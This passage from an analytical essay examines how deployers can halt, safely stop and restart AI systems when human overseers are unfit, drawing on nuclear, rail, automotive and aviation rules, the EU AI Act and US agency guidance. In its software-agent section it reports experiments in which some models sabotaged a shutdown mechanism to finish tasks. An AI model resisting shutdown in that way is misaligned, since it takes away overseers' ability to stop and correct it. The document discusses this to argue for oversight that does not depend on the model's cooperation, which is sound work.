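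Penalties that deter pranks can also deter necessary halts. Suppose a halt costs a company $2,000, and leaving an unfit overseer in place costs it $50,000 on average in uncaught errors. The company gains from a halt whenever the chance that the overseer is unfit exceeds 4 per cent. At that threshold, 24 out of 25 halts will turn out to be needless. An employee who risks a reprimand for each needless halt, and nothing for staying quiet, will wait until she is almost certain that the overseer is unfit.

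London's railway byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". That wording suits a railway used by strangers, but in a company's rules it could penalise an employee who made an honest but bad mistake. A rule that protects anyone acting in good faith would cover her, and the company could still punish someone who falsely claimed, out of spite, that a colleague was drunk. Good faith is hard to disprove, so the company should ask everyone who orders a halt to note at the time what they saw. If an employee keeps halting the system for poor reasons, her manager can retrain her or take away her authority to halt it, without accusing her of lying.

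## Refusing deployment before oversight is shown to work

People hesitate to halt a running AI system partly because others rely on it. Nobody relies on a system that hasn't started, so a rule can require the deployer to prove, before starting it, that competent overseers are in place and can do the job. Green proposed something similar for government algorithms. Nuclear regulators have required qualified crews for decades, but AI law has adopted only parts of the idea.

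### A qualified crew as a condition of the licence

US nuclear plants may not run a reactor without a minimum number of licensed operators on shift. The NRC published this rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), in July 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to ensure that crews could handle emergencies as well as normal running. A single running reactor with its own control room needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on site. A plant that runs with fewer people breaches a condition of its licence.

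The NRC's standard technical specifications, which plants adapt as part of their licences, let a crew fall below the minimum size for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, such as a sudden illness. The plant must act immediately to fill the gap. A deployer with a single overseer can't copy this allowance because it would have no one left, whereas a reactor crew that loses one member still has three.

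Keeping a minimum crew on every shift requires employing many more people than are on duty at once. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. Four posts take at least 17 people. A deployer that promises constant oversight but employs two overseers can staff one post for less than half the week.

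Each of the plant's operators holds a personal licence. The eCFR lists its conditions, which include a requalification programme, a medical examination every two years and a ban on alcohol in the plant's protected area. Under a rule reproduced by FindLaw, a company with a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, must also have its training programme in place at least 18 months before the scheduled date for loading fuel. An AI deployer that looks for overseers in the week of the launch will have to delay the launch or lower its standards.

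Plants can ask for exemptions from the staffing minimum through a process described in the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*. Under Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules in the eCFR, applicants instead propose their own staffing plan and support it with human-factors analysis, a study of what the work demands of people. This approach suits AI better than a fixed number does, because AI systems differ from each other more than reactors do. It is also easier to abuse, because the company writing the analysis would like a small crew.

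Part 53 lets a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if protecting the public requires immediate action and no adequate action within those conditions is apparent. According to the eCFR, at least a senior operator or a generally licensed operator must still approve the departure, so the exception doesn't remove the need for qualified people.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or triage emergency patients. The rules divide responsibility for oversight between the developer and the deployer.

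According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which shows the text as amended to July 2026, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and the setting where it is used.

The article then lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Much of the list matches the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly, which gives them epistemic access. For causal power, they must be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with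 a stop button or similar procedure. The article covers self-control in much less detail. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak safeguard against a bias that persists after training. The article doesn't mention fatigue, intoxication or overload.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the deployer also may not act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The London police officers Green cites overestimated how often such matches were correct, so the exemption may remove the second check where it is needed.

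Article 26 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives the job to an untrained nurse would break this rule even if the software never made a mistake. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

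This duty to suspend is poorly suited to cases where the overseer is unfit. It concerns systems that may be dangerous even when the deployer follows the instructions, and a deployer whose overseer is asleep probably isn't following them. That deployer is already breaking the law, but Article 26 doesn't expressly require it to keep the system off until a fit overseer arrives. A court might infer such a duty, but a deployer would do better to write it into its own rules.

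Neither article specifies how many overseers a system needs, how long they may work or what share of errors they must catch. Neither requires a test of the overseer and the system together, so a deployer may try to prove competence with certificates alone. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which could settle some of these questions. Its wording will matter because the Act presumes that a developer complies if it follows a standard the EU has formally recognised.

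The duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must still comply by a later deadline. A private company that wants to avoid the oversight rules therefore has a reason to launch early.

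### What US federal agencies must do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) already sets binding minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. The memorandum, known as M-25-21, comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact with or without a human reviewer, so an agency can't avoid the label by adding one.

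Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment and records any concerns. The official who accepts the risk receives those comments and must sign the decision. The signature shows who was responsible, which makes it harder for the agency to blame a junior employee later.

The agency must also train the people who operate the AI, and periodically assess them, on the particular system they use. Articles 14 and 26 don't expressly require anyone to assess overseers. The memorandum does, but it sets no pass mark, so an agency could meet the requirement with a short quiz. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm.

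Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these minimum practices. They must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Unlike the EU's duty to suspend, this duty clearly covers failures of oversight, because the practices include training and human oversight. An agency that hasn't trained its operators must stop using the system even if nobody has found a fault in it.

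The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The first ground is sensible for cases like the hospital's, where the system running alone might be safer than a hurried doctor. The second is easier to stretch, because an agency that has hired too few overseers could call the shortage an obstacle.

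The memorandum also asks chief AI officers to champion AI in their agencies, so the person who decides on waivers has an interest in granting them. As safeguards, the officer can't delegate the decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons.

Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still follow the practices where practicable. Some exemption is necessary because an agency can't learn how overseers cope with a system without trying it. But the memorandum sets no maximum length for a pilot, and repeatedly extending one amounts to deploying the system without the safeguards.

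Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well agencies met the deadline. Agencies have to publish summaries of their waivers, or state that they have none, but they only have to be ready to show OMB the records of how they carried out the practices. The memorandum gives the public no rights it can enforce. When one commenter on the memorandum's 2024 predecessor doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using an AI system, OMB (2024) replied that the AI in Government Act supported its authority to do so.

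### Should agencies have suspended Grok?

In early 2026, Grok, the AI model built by Elon Musk's company xAI, was generating sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Authorities in several countries opened investigations, but US agencies went on using it. In *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the agencies had both the authority and an obligation to suspend Grok until they had completed a full safety review.

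Branch starts from the principle that an agency's approval of an AI system is never permanent. If new evidence reveals risks that the agency can't adequately reduce, it has to stop using the system. Branch contends that Grok had reached that point. More than 30 organisations had warned the White House about Grok's safeguards months before, and after xAI announced fixes, testers could still get sexualised images from Grok's own website and app. An agency could suspend its use of Grok without a new law and without presuming that xAI had done anything wrong.

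Musk said that he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors, and that Grok made images only when users asked, sometimes after "adversarial hacking" of its prompts. Branch replies that agencies can't call a system controlled if users can predictably get around its safeguards. To the objection that all language models have flaws, Branch answers that agencies must judge the specific system under review. That is right in principle, but an agency still needs a threshold, or it would have to suspend every model whose safeguards someone had bypassed.

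The text of M-25-21 is a better reason to doubt that agencies had to suspend Grok everywhere. Its duty to discontinue applies to particular high-impact uses, which don't include asking Grok to tidy up an email. The memorandum also doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, so it would be little help with the classified defence networks where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that Grok would run. Abuse of Grok by members of the public is also weak evidence about whether a trained caseworker would notice its mistakes in a benefits decision.

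Agencies clearly had the authority to suspend Grok, but Branch goes too far in claiming that they were obliged to do so across the government. It would have been easier to defend a narrower demand that each agency list its uses of Grok, identify the high-impact ones and suspend any that lacked the required tests, monitoring or trained operators. xAI's failure to control the model would still have counted as evidence, because an agency that relies on a supplier's safeguards has to know whether they work.

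### When the supplier refuses

Suppliers can make human oversight a condition of using their products. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review the output of its model Claude in certain consumer uses, such as legal or medical advice, before it reaches the people affected. Suppliers can also prohibit a use entirely. Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which led to two lawsuits in 2026.

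A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, so nobody can catch a mistake before it kills someone. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats them as undisputed.

The defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, began using a special version of Claude in March 2025. The terms of use always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department accepted those terms for months, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

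Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

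The department didn't want a supplier to have a veto. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the department's case more generally, arguing that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk to operations even if it means no harm.

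Both sides had a point, since a developer usually knows more about how its model fails, while a military knows more about the operation and has to be able to count on its equipment. But Anthropic had less control than the word "veto" suggests, because it couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. A supplier in that position can refuse to agree to a use, but it depends on the customer to keep to the agreement.

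Anthropic didn't give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under a statute on sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The department remained free to choose another supplier. The judgment made an earlier injunction against the government permanent, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

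The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied "manipulate" to restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, and did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

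The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. Judge Lin was describing a contract clause that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the appeals court was concerned with what the model is trained to refuse. The appeals ruling lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

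On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The defence department's exclusion remains in force for now.

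Until the courts settle this, a supplier that insists on human oversight of military AI risks losing defence work, even if its reasons are sincere. It is in a better position if it raises the condition before the customer depends on the product. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests how disruptive a late refusal can be. A supplier could also tie the restriction to evidence, for instance by agreeing to lift it once the system passes a specified test. The customer would then know what was required, and the two sides could argue about test results, though this wouldn't satisfy a customer who objects to any condition.

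### A test that a deployer can fail

Evidence of good oversight means little unless the deployer has said beforehand what result would stop the launch. Suppose the deployer's safety plan assumes that overseers catch at least 70 per cent of the system's errors, and it tests the team on 200 planted errors. Catching 140 would match the assumption exactly, but the true rate could easily be 65 per cent. The team has to catch at least 153 for the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval to be above 70 per cent.

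Under this demanding pass mark, a team that really catches 75 per cent of errors would fail about two times in three, even though it is good enough. A team that catches 80 per cent would pass about nine times in ten. The deployer should choose the mark before it sees the scores. It can accept a lower mark where a mistake does little harm, or use a larger test so that fewer good teams fail.

The hospital could run this test before any patient depends on the system, by having overseers review the system's proposals for past patients. If half the cases contained errors, a test with 200 errors would need 400 cases, which would take 20 hours to review at three minutes each. But people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. With one error in every 50 cases, the test would need 10,000 cases and 500 hours. The shorter test is more practical but probably overstates how well the overseers catch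 errors, so the hospital should treat its result as provisional and keep planting errors after launch.

The checklist below combines these requirements. The deployer should not start the system while any item counts as a failure.

| What the deployer must show | Evidence to demand | Who signs | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers catch enough errors | Results for at least 200 planted errors, mixed with correct cases | A reviewer outside the project | A score below the mark set beforehand, or too many correct outputs rejected |
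| Every shift has enough overseers | A three-month rota, measured checking times and named relief staff | The manager of the overseers | Any shift without a fit, authorised overseer, or with more checks than the staff have time for |
| An overseer can stop the system | Timed drills, including one at night | The outside reviewer | The stop takes longer than the system needs to do serious damage |
| Overseers accept the job | A statement from each that they have the training, time and authority they need | Each overseer | Any refusal, until the deployer fixes the cause or appoints someone else |
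| The use is permitted | The developer's instructions, the supplier's contract and any waivers | The deployer's lawyer | A prohibited use, or a waiver with no end date |
| The evidence is current | A record of changes to the model, the workload and the staff | The outside reviewer | A significant change since the tests |
| Someone accepts the remaining risk | All the reviewer's comments, including objections | A named executive whose pay doesn't depend on the launch | No signature, or one given before the review was finished |

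## How to stop safely when the overseer drops out, and when to restart

A deployer that has passed every item on that checklist still has to plan for its overseer falling asleep or walking out. Cutting the system's power at once can itself cause an accident. If a self-driving car switched itself off on a motorway because its driver had fainted, nothing would be steering it.

### Three ways to stop a machine

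IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

Category 0 is fine for a small drill, which stops almost at once. A heavy spinning drum may coast for minutes without power, but its motor could brake it in seconds, so category 1 is faster as well as gentler. A robot arm with no brake may need category 2, because only its motors keep it from dropping its load. But category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine can move again unexpectedly. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, permits only categories 0 and 1.

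The order of the steps also matters when shutting down a chemical plant. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. A reactor may hold hot material under pressure in the middle of a reaction. If someone cuts the power to everything, the cooling pumps stop while the reaction continues. Trained operators might instead shut off the supply of raw material and keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down. If they don't respond to an alarm, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a safe state, in which the stopped plant causes no further harm. Engineers commonly design that system to shut the plant down if the system itself loses power or its signal. If the automatic shutdown fails, relief valves and physical containment provide further protection.

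The automatic system can fail through sabotage as well as faults. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

When an AI system's overseer is unfit, a controlled stop is usually better than an abrupt one. If only the overseer has failed, the system is probably working as well as before and can carry out a short shutdown that the deployer has already tested. For example, a self-driving car whose driver has fainted can still steer itself to the side of the road. But if the system itself is behaving dangerously, giving it time to wind down is risky.

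### The train that stopped and then rolled away

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, just over seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He left it unattended overnight with one locomotive running, which kept up the pressure in the air brakes. He had also set some hand brakes, but too few to hold the train by themselves.

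Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. According to Perez, with no locomotive running, the air pressure leaked away, and the train began to roll shortly before 1 a.m. It derailed in the town centre at about 1:15 a.m., and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotive's air brakes still on, so the train stayed still and the hand brakes falsely appeared to be enough. A proper test would have released the air brakes first. Similarly, a deployer has to check that a system in any safe state stays safe when it loses whatever might fail next.

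The firefighters didn't know that the engine they were shutting down was holding the train in place. In response, Transport Canada ordered railways to lock the cabs of unattended locomotives and to stop leaving trains with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on main track. US regulators issued similar rules. These rules changed how railways secure a train after it has stopped, a step that is easy to neglect once the emergency seems to be over.

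### Treating silence as a reason to stop

A dead-man's device stops a machine when the person controlling it stops doing something, such as holding a lever. Nobody has to diagnose the person, because the device responds the same way whether they have fainted, fallen asleep or left. It can fail if an incapacitated person's body keeps doing the required thing, as the driver's legs did at Waterfall.

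Hand-held controls for industrial robots often have a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, and stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. The Waterfall pedal also had a middle position, but holding it there took too little force. So the signal that keeps a system running should be hard for an unfit person to produce.

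Railways applied the same principle to communication. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, the guard of a stalled train walked back along the line and fixed small explosive charges to the rail at a quarter, a half and at least three-quarters of a mile behind it. When a following train set off a charge, its driver had to stop and then proceed cautiously. He had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

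A later method also warned the rest of the network. A crew clipped a wire across the two rails, which made the signalling system mark that section of track as occupied and turn the signals protecting it to danger. An AI system that has stopped can disrupt other systems that still rely on its output, so its status should change to "stopped" in a way they can all detect.

A system that stops when its overseer goes silent will also stop when a radio breaks or a network connection drops, even if the overseer is alert. The deployer can reduce these unnecessary stops by giving the overseer a second way to respond. It shouldn't let the system carry on instead, because silence from a failed connection looks the same as silence from an overseer who has died.

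### What a car must do when its driver doesn't respond

Two United Nations car regulations turn these ideas into exact timings. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways at up to 130 km/h and the driver may do other things but must be available to take over. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance, in which the car helps with steering and speed but the driver must watch the road throughout.

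Regulation 157 requires the car to look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't found at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it must give a warning immediately. If the driver still doesn't respond within 15 seconds, the car must issue a "transition demand", a visual signal with a sound or vibration that tells the driver to take over. If the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car issues the demand without warning first. Any film or game on the car's own screen stops when the demand begins.

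After at most four seconds, the car's demand that the driver take over must become more insistent. Putting a hand on the steering wheel ends the demand only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive or the driver actively overrides the system. If nobody takes over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

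The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it begins this manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in that time, and it needs about another 160 metres to stop. Counting the 30 and 15 seconds allowed earlier, a car whose driver fainted just after blinking could travel more than two kilometres before it stopped. This is tolerable only because the car must be able to drive itself safely throughout.

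A car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard, so the regulation requires the car to stop where this reduces the risk most in the circumstances. A car that drives itself at more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there.

The driver-assistance rules allow much less time, because the driver is supposed to catch the car's mistakes. Under the original text of Regulation 171, a car travelling above 10 km/h must warn drivers who have looked away from the road for five seconds. It must strengthen the warning within another three seconds, and tell them to take control within five more. It must start coming to a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the first strengthened warning. A driver can therefore look away for at most 18 seconds before the car begins to stop.

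| | Automated lane keeping (157) | Driver assistance (171) |
|---|---|---|
| What the driver must do | Stay available to take over | Watch the road with hands on the wheel |
| What sets off a warning | Fewer than two signs of availability in 30 seconds | Eyes off the road for 5 seconds, or hands off the wheel for 5 seconds (10 if the eyes are on the road) |
| When the warning escalates | A demand to take over within 15 seconds, stronger after at most 4 more | Within 3 seconds for eyes, 10 for hands |
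| When the car starts to stop itself | No sooner than 10 seconds after the demand | No later than 10 seconds after the first stronger warning |
| When the driver can switch the system on again | After a new engine start | After a new engine start, at least if the car has had to begin stopping itself more than once |

The automated system has a minimum wait because a driver who has been reading needs time to understand the traffic. For driver assistance, a maximum wait is more important because every extra second passes without a working safeguard. An AI deployer can choose between these approaches based on how long its system can safely run unwatched, and should assume close to zero if it doesn't know.

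These rules don't apply to test cars like Uber's, but the timings show what its software lacked. On the first lap, the driver in Tempe looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds. Under the driver-assistance limits, the car would have begun to stop at least eight seconds before she looked up. She could have reset the timer with brief glances at the road, since a look of 200 milliseconds may be enough to count. Regulation 171 therefore also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short lapses, but doesn't specify how.

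The lock-outs are less impressive, because restarting the engine takes a few seconds and shows little about whether the driver is rested or willing to pay attention. It does prevent someone from switching the system back on by reflex. The driver-assistance rules also state that current monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

Regulators have since given driver-assistance systems more freedom. One amendment provides for systems that start manoeuvres themselves or don't ask drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs, an online tracker of vehicle rules, lists it as adopted (*UN R171*, 2024). In 2026 a UN working party sent another draft for a vote in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but warned that driver assistance might come too close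 to automated driving. If it does, drivers will have more reason to treat it as automated, even though they must still notice its mistakes.

### Cars that refuse to start

Stopping an unfit driver before the car moves would be safer. The US infrastructure law of 2021 told the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to require technology in new passenger cars that detects impairment and prevents or limits driving. Carmakers could monitor how a person drives, measure blood alcohol without a breath test, or do both. Congress cited an estimate that such technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

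NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 but missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule. It still had not issued one in January 2026, when the House of Representatives voted down a proposal to cut off funding for the mandate. Carmakers would have two to three years to comply after a final rule.

One objection is that even very accurate technology would strand many sober people. Suppose a driver tries to start a car 1,000 times a year and it wrongly refuses once in every 10,000 attempts. Its owner would be stranded about once in ten years, but 200 million such cars would produce 20 million false refusals a year, or about 55,000 a day. Some of the stranded drivers would be trying to reach a hospital or escape a violent partner.

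Critics also object to surveillance. The law requires the technology to work passively, so it would check every driver on every trip, and the law sets no rules on what data carmakers may store or share. Carmakers could address much of this objection by keeping the readings inside the car and deleting them after each trip. The law doesn't require any way for the police or anyone else to disable a car remotely, though opponents call the technology a "kill switch".

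The law's phrase "prevent or limit" allows different responses at different moments. Refusing to start may be right in a driveway, but a car that detects impairment at 100 km/h has to slow down and find somewhere to stop.

AI deployers have an easier problem than carmakers because they can call in a colleague to replace an overseer who fails a check, while a lone driver on a country road has no relief. If the check wrongly stops an overseer from logging in, the delay may be only a few minutes. Deployers can therefore accept a more sensitive check at the start of a shift, as long as a relief overseer is available and nobody is punished for being turned away.

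### Stopping a software agent

Suppose an AI agent orders supplies for a company and pays the invoices, and an overseer must approve each payment. Then the overseer stops answering.

Requests to approve payments should expire, perhaps after ten minutes. If the software approved unanswered requests, every payment would go through while the overseer was unconscious. If requests stayed open, a relief overseer who arrived an hour later might rush through dozens of them, some based on prices or bank balances that had since changed. After a request expires, the agent has to ask again with current information.

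The company should then stop the agent from taking on new work and withdraw its permissions, starting with those that allow irreversible harm, such as making payments or deleting records. Perez points out that a model's output has no effect until ordinary software carries it out. The company can therefore withdraw permissions by cancelling the passwords and digital keys this software uses, whatever the model produces.

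Instructing the model to stop is less dependable than cancelling a key. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. These tests were contrived and don't show how often models would do this in real use. But cancelling a key takes no more effort than sending an instruction, so a deployer has little reason to rely on the instruction.

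Withdrawing every permission at once would resemble a category 0 stop and could leave work half done. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. For example, the purchasing agent may have scheduled a bank transfer for midnight. If the company closes the agent's access to the bank before anyone cancels the transfer, the bank will still send the money.

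The company needs a list, written in advance, of which kinds of task to finish, reverse or freeze, and in what order. Ordinary software or a person should work through the list, because no fit overseer is there to check the agent's judgment. If the agent is already doing something unauthorised or interfering with the shutdown, the company should instead cut all its access immediately, even if this leaves tasks half-finished.

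Finally, the company calls a relief overseer and leaves the agent in its safe state until one arrives. But other people may depend on what the agent was doing. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which would take days, and people would still need water in the meantime. A hospital or power company therefore has to prepare a substitute for its system before it can call the system safe when stopped.

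Expiry detects only overseers who go silent, not one who approves every payment after two seconds. The software could reject approvals that come faster than anyone could read the invoice, but an overseer who has stopped caring can learn to wait before clicking. Planted errors are still a better check for this kind of inattention.

The company can run a drill to check that the safe state holds. It stops the agent, then switches off, one by one, anything a stranger might switch off, such as a server or a monitoring account, and checks that nothing starts up again. The hand brakes at Nantes should have been tested this way.

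### When a person may return

US transport workers who break federal drug and alcohol rules may not return to safety-critical work until they have completed the process set out in 49 CFR Part 40.

A "substance abuse professional", a specially trained clinician or counsellor, first assesses the worker and prescribes education or treatment. Neither the worker nor the employer can seek a milder assessment from someone else. Afterwards, the same professional reassesses the worker and tells the employer whether the worker has complied. The worker must then test negative for prohibited drugs and have an alcohol reading below 0.02. In the 12 months after returning, the worker faces at least six unannounced tests, and the professional can extend the testing to up to five years.

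The professional reports on the treatment, but the employer decides whether to return the worker to duty, and may refuse even a worker who has passed. This division also suits AI oversight, because a manager who is short of staff would be tempted to judge the treatment a success, and the professional doesn't know whether the team needs the person.

Most unfit overseers need something much simpler than a procedure designed for drug and alcohol violations. A tired overseer needs sleep, and tiredness is unusual in that time alone will cure it. One who missed too many planted errors needs training and a new test. One who had too much to check needs no assessment, because the fault lies in the workload. Sending all of them through the same procedure as drug and alcohol violators would discourage people from admitting that they are tired.

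The unannounced follow-up tests are worth copying more widely. Someone who has just been retrained will probably be careful for a week or two, so the company learns more from errors it plants a few months later.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, the European regulator and others followed the next day, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March. The FAA's order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could complete their flights.

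The FAA grounded the aircraft on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. It required much more before lifting the order 20 months later, in November 2020. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Airlines had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots needed new training, including simulator time, and the FAA had to approve each US airline's training programme.

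An organisation that wrongly approved a system shouldn't be the only one to judge whether the problem is fixed. The FAA itself approved Boeing's redesign of the 737 MAX. It also took back the job of certifying each newly built MAX as airworthy, after years of delegating much of its certification work to Boeing's employees. The European regulator did its own review and didn't lift its ban until January 2021.

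Perez points out that the FAA set no date for the fleet's return and didn't require the accident investigations to finish first. The same was true when it grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires. Airlines could fly the 787 again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. In both cases, flights could resume once the risk was gone. Telling whether a repair has removed a risk still requires a good idea of what caused it.

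The aircraft had a design fault that Boeing could repair, but an AI system halted because of its overseer may have no fault. Its deployer has to repair the oversight, and the evidence the deployer needs before restarting the system depends on what went wrong.

### Conditions for restarting an AI system

Before any restart, someone should deal with the tasks that the halt interrupted and review the unfit overseer's recent decisions, at least those that can still do harm. A fit, authorised overseer should also have read the record of the halt and agreed to take over. The other conditions depend on the cause of the halt.

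| Why the system stopped | What the deployer must show | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer was ill, tired, drunk or absent | A fit replacement is in place for the rest of the shift | The person who ordered the halt |
| The overseer lacked skill | A replacement who has passed the test, or the same person after training and a new test | A manager outside the product team |
| The work was too much for anyone | Fewer actions or more overseers, with measured checking times that fit | A manager outside the product team |
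| The overseer couldn't intervene | A stop control that worked in a timed drill | A reviewer outside the project |
| Nobody noticed for a long time | An explanation of the failure, and monitoring that catches a staged lapse | A reviewer outside the organisation, if the system can cause serious harm |

Halting should be easier than restarting. One person's reasonable belief is enough for a halt, but a restart needs evidence and the agreement of at least two people, including the person who decides and the overseer who takes over. If they can't agree, the system stays off. This imbalance is wrong for a system that is dangerous to leave off, so the deployer of such a system has to spend more on relief staff to keep halts short.

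The person who ordered the halt may be reluctant to reverse it, or colleagues who are waiting may press them to do so. For a halt of an hour or less, a written list of restart conditions is probably enough protection. In the table, people outside the product team make decisions about longer halts, as they do for other slow decisions.

In the hospital example, the second nurse arrives at about 3:40 a.m. She reads the charge nurse's notes, confirms that she is fit to work, and checks that someone has reassessed the waiting patients her colleague approved. The doctor's ratings stand for the five or so patients who arrived during the halt. The charge nurse then switches the system back on and, for the first hour, asks the new overseer to explain a decision every 15 minutes instead of every two hours.

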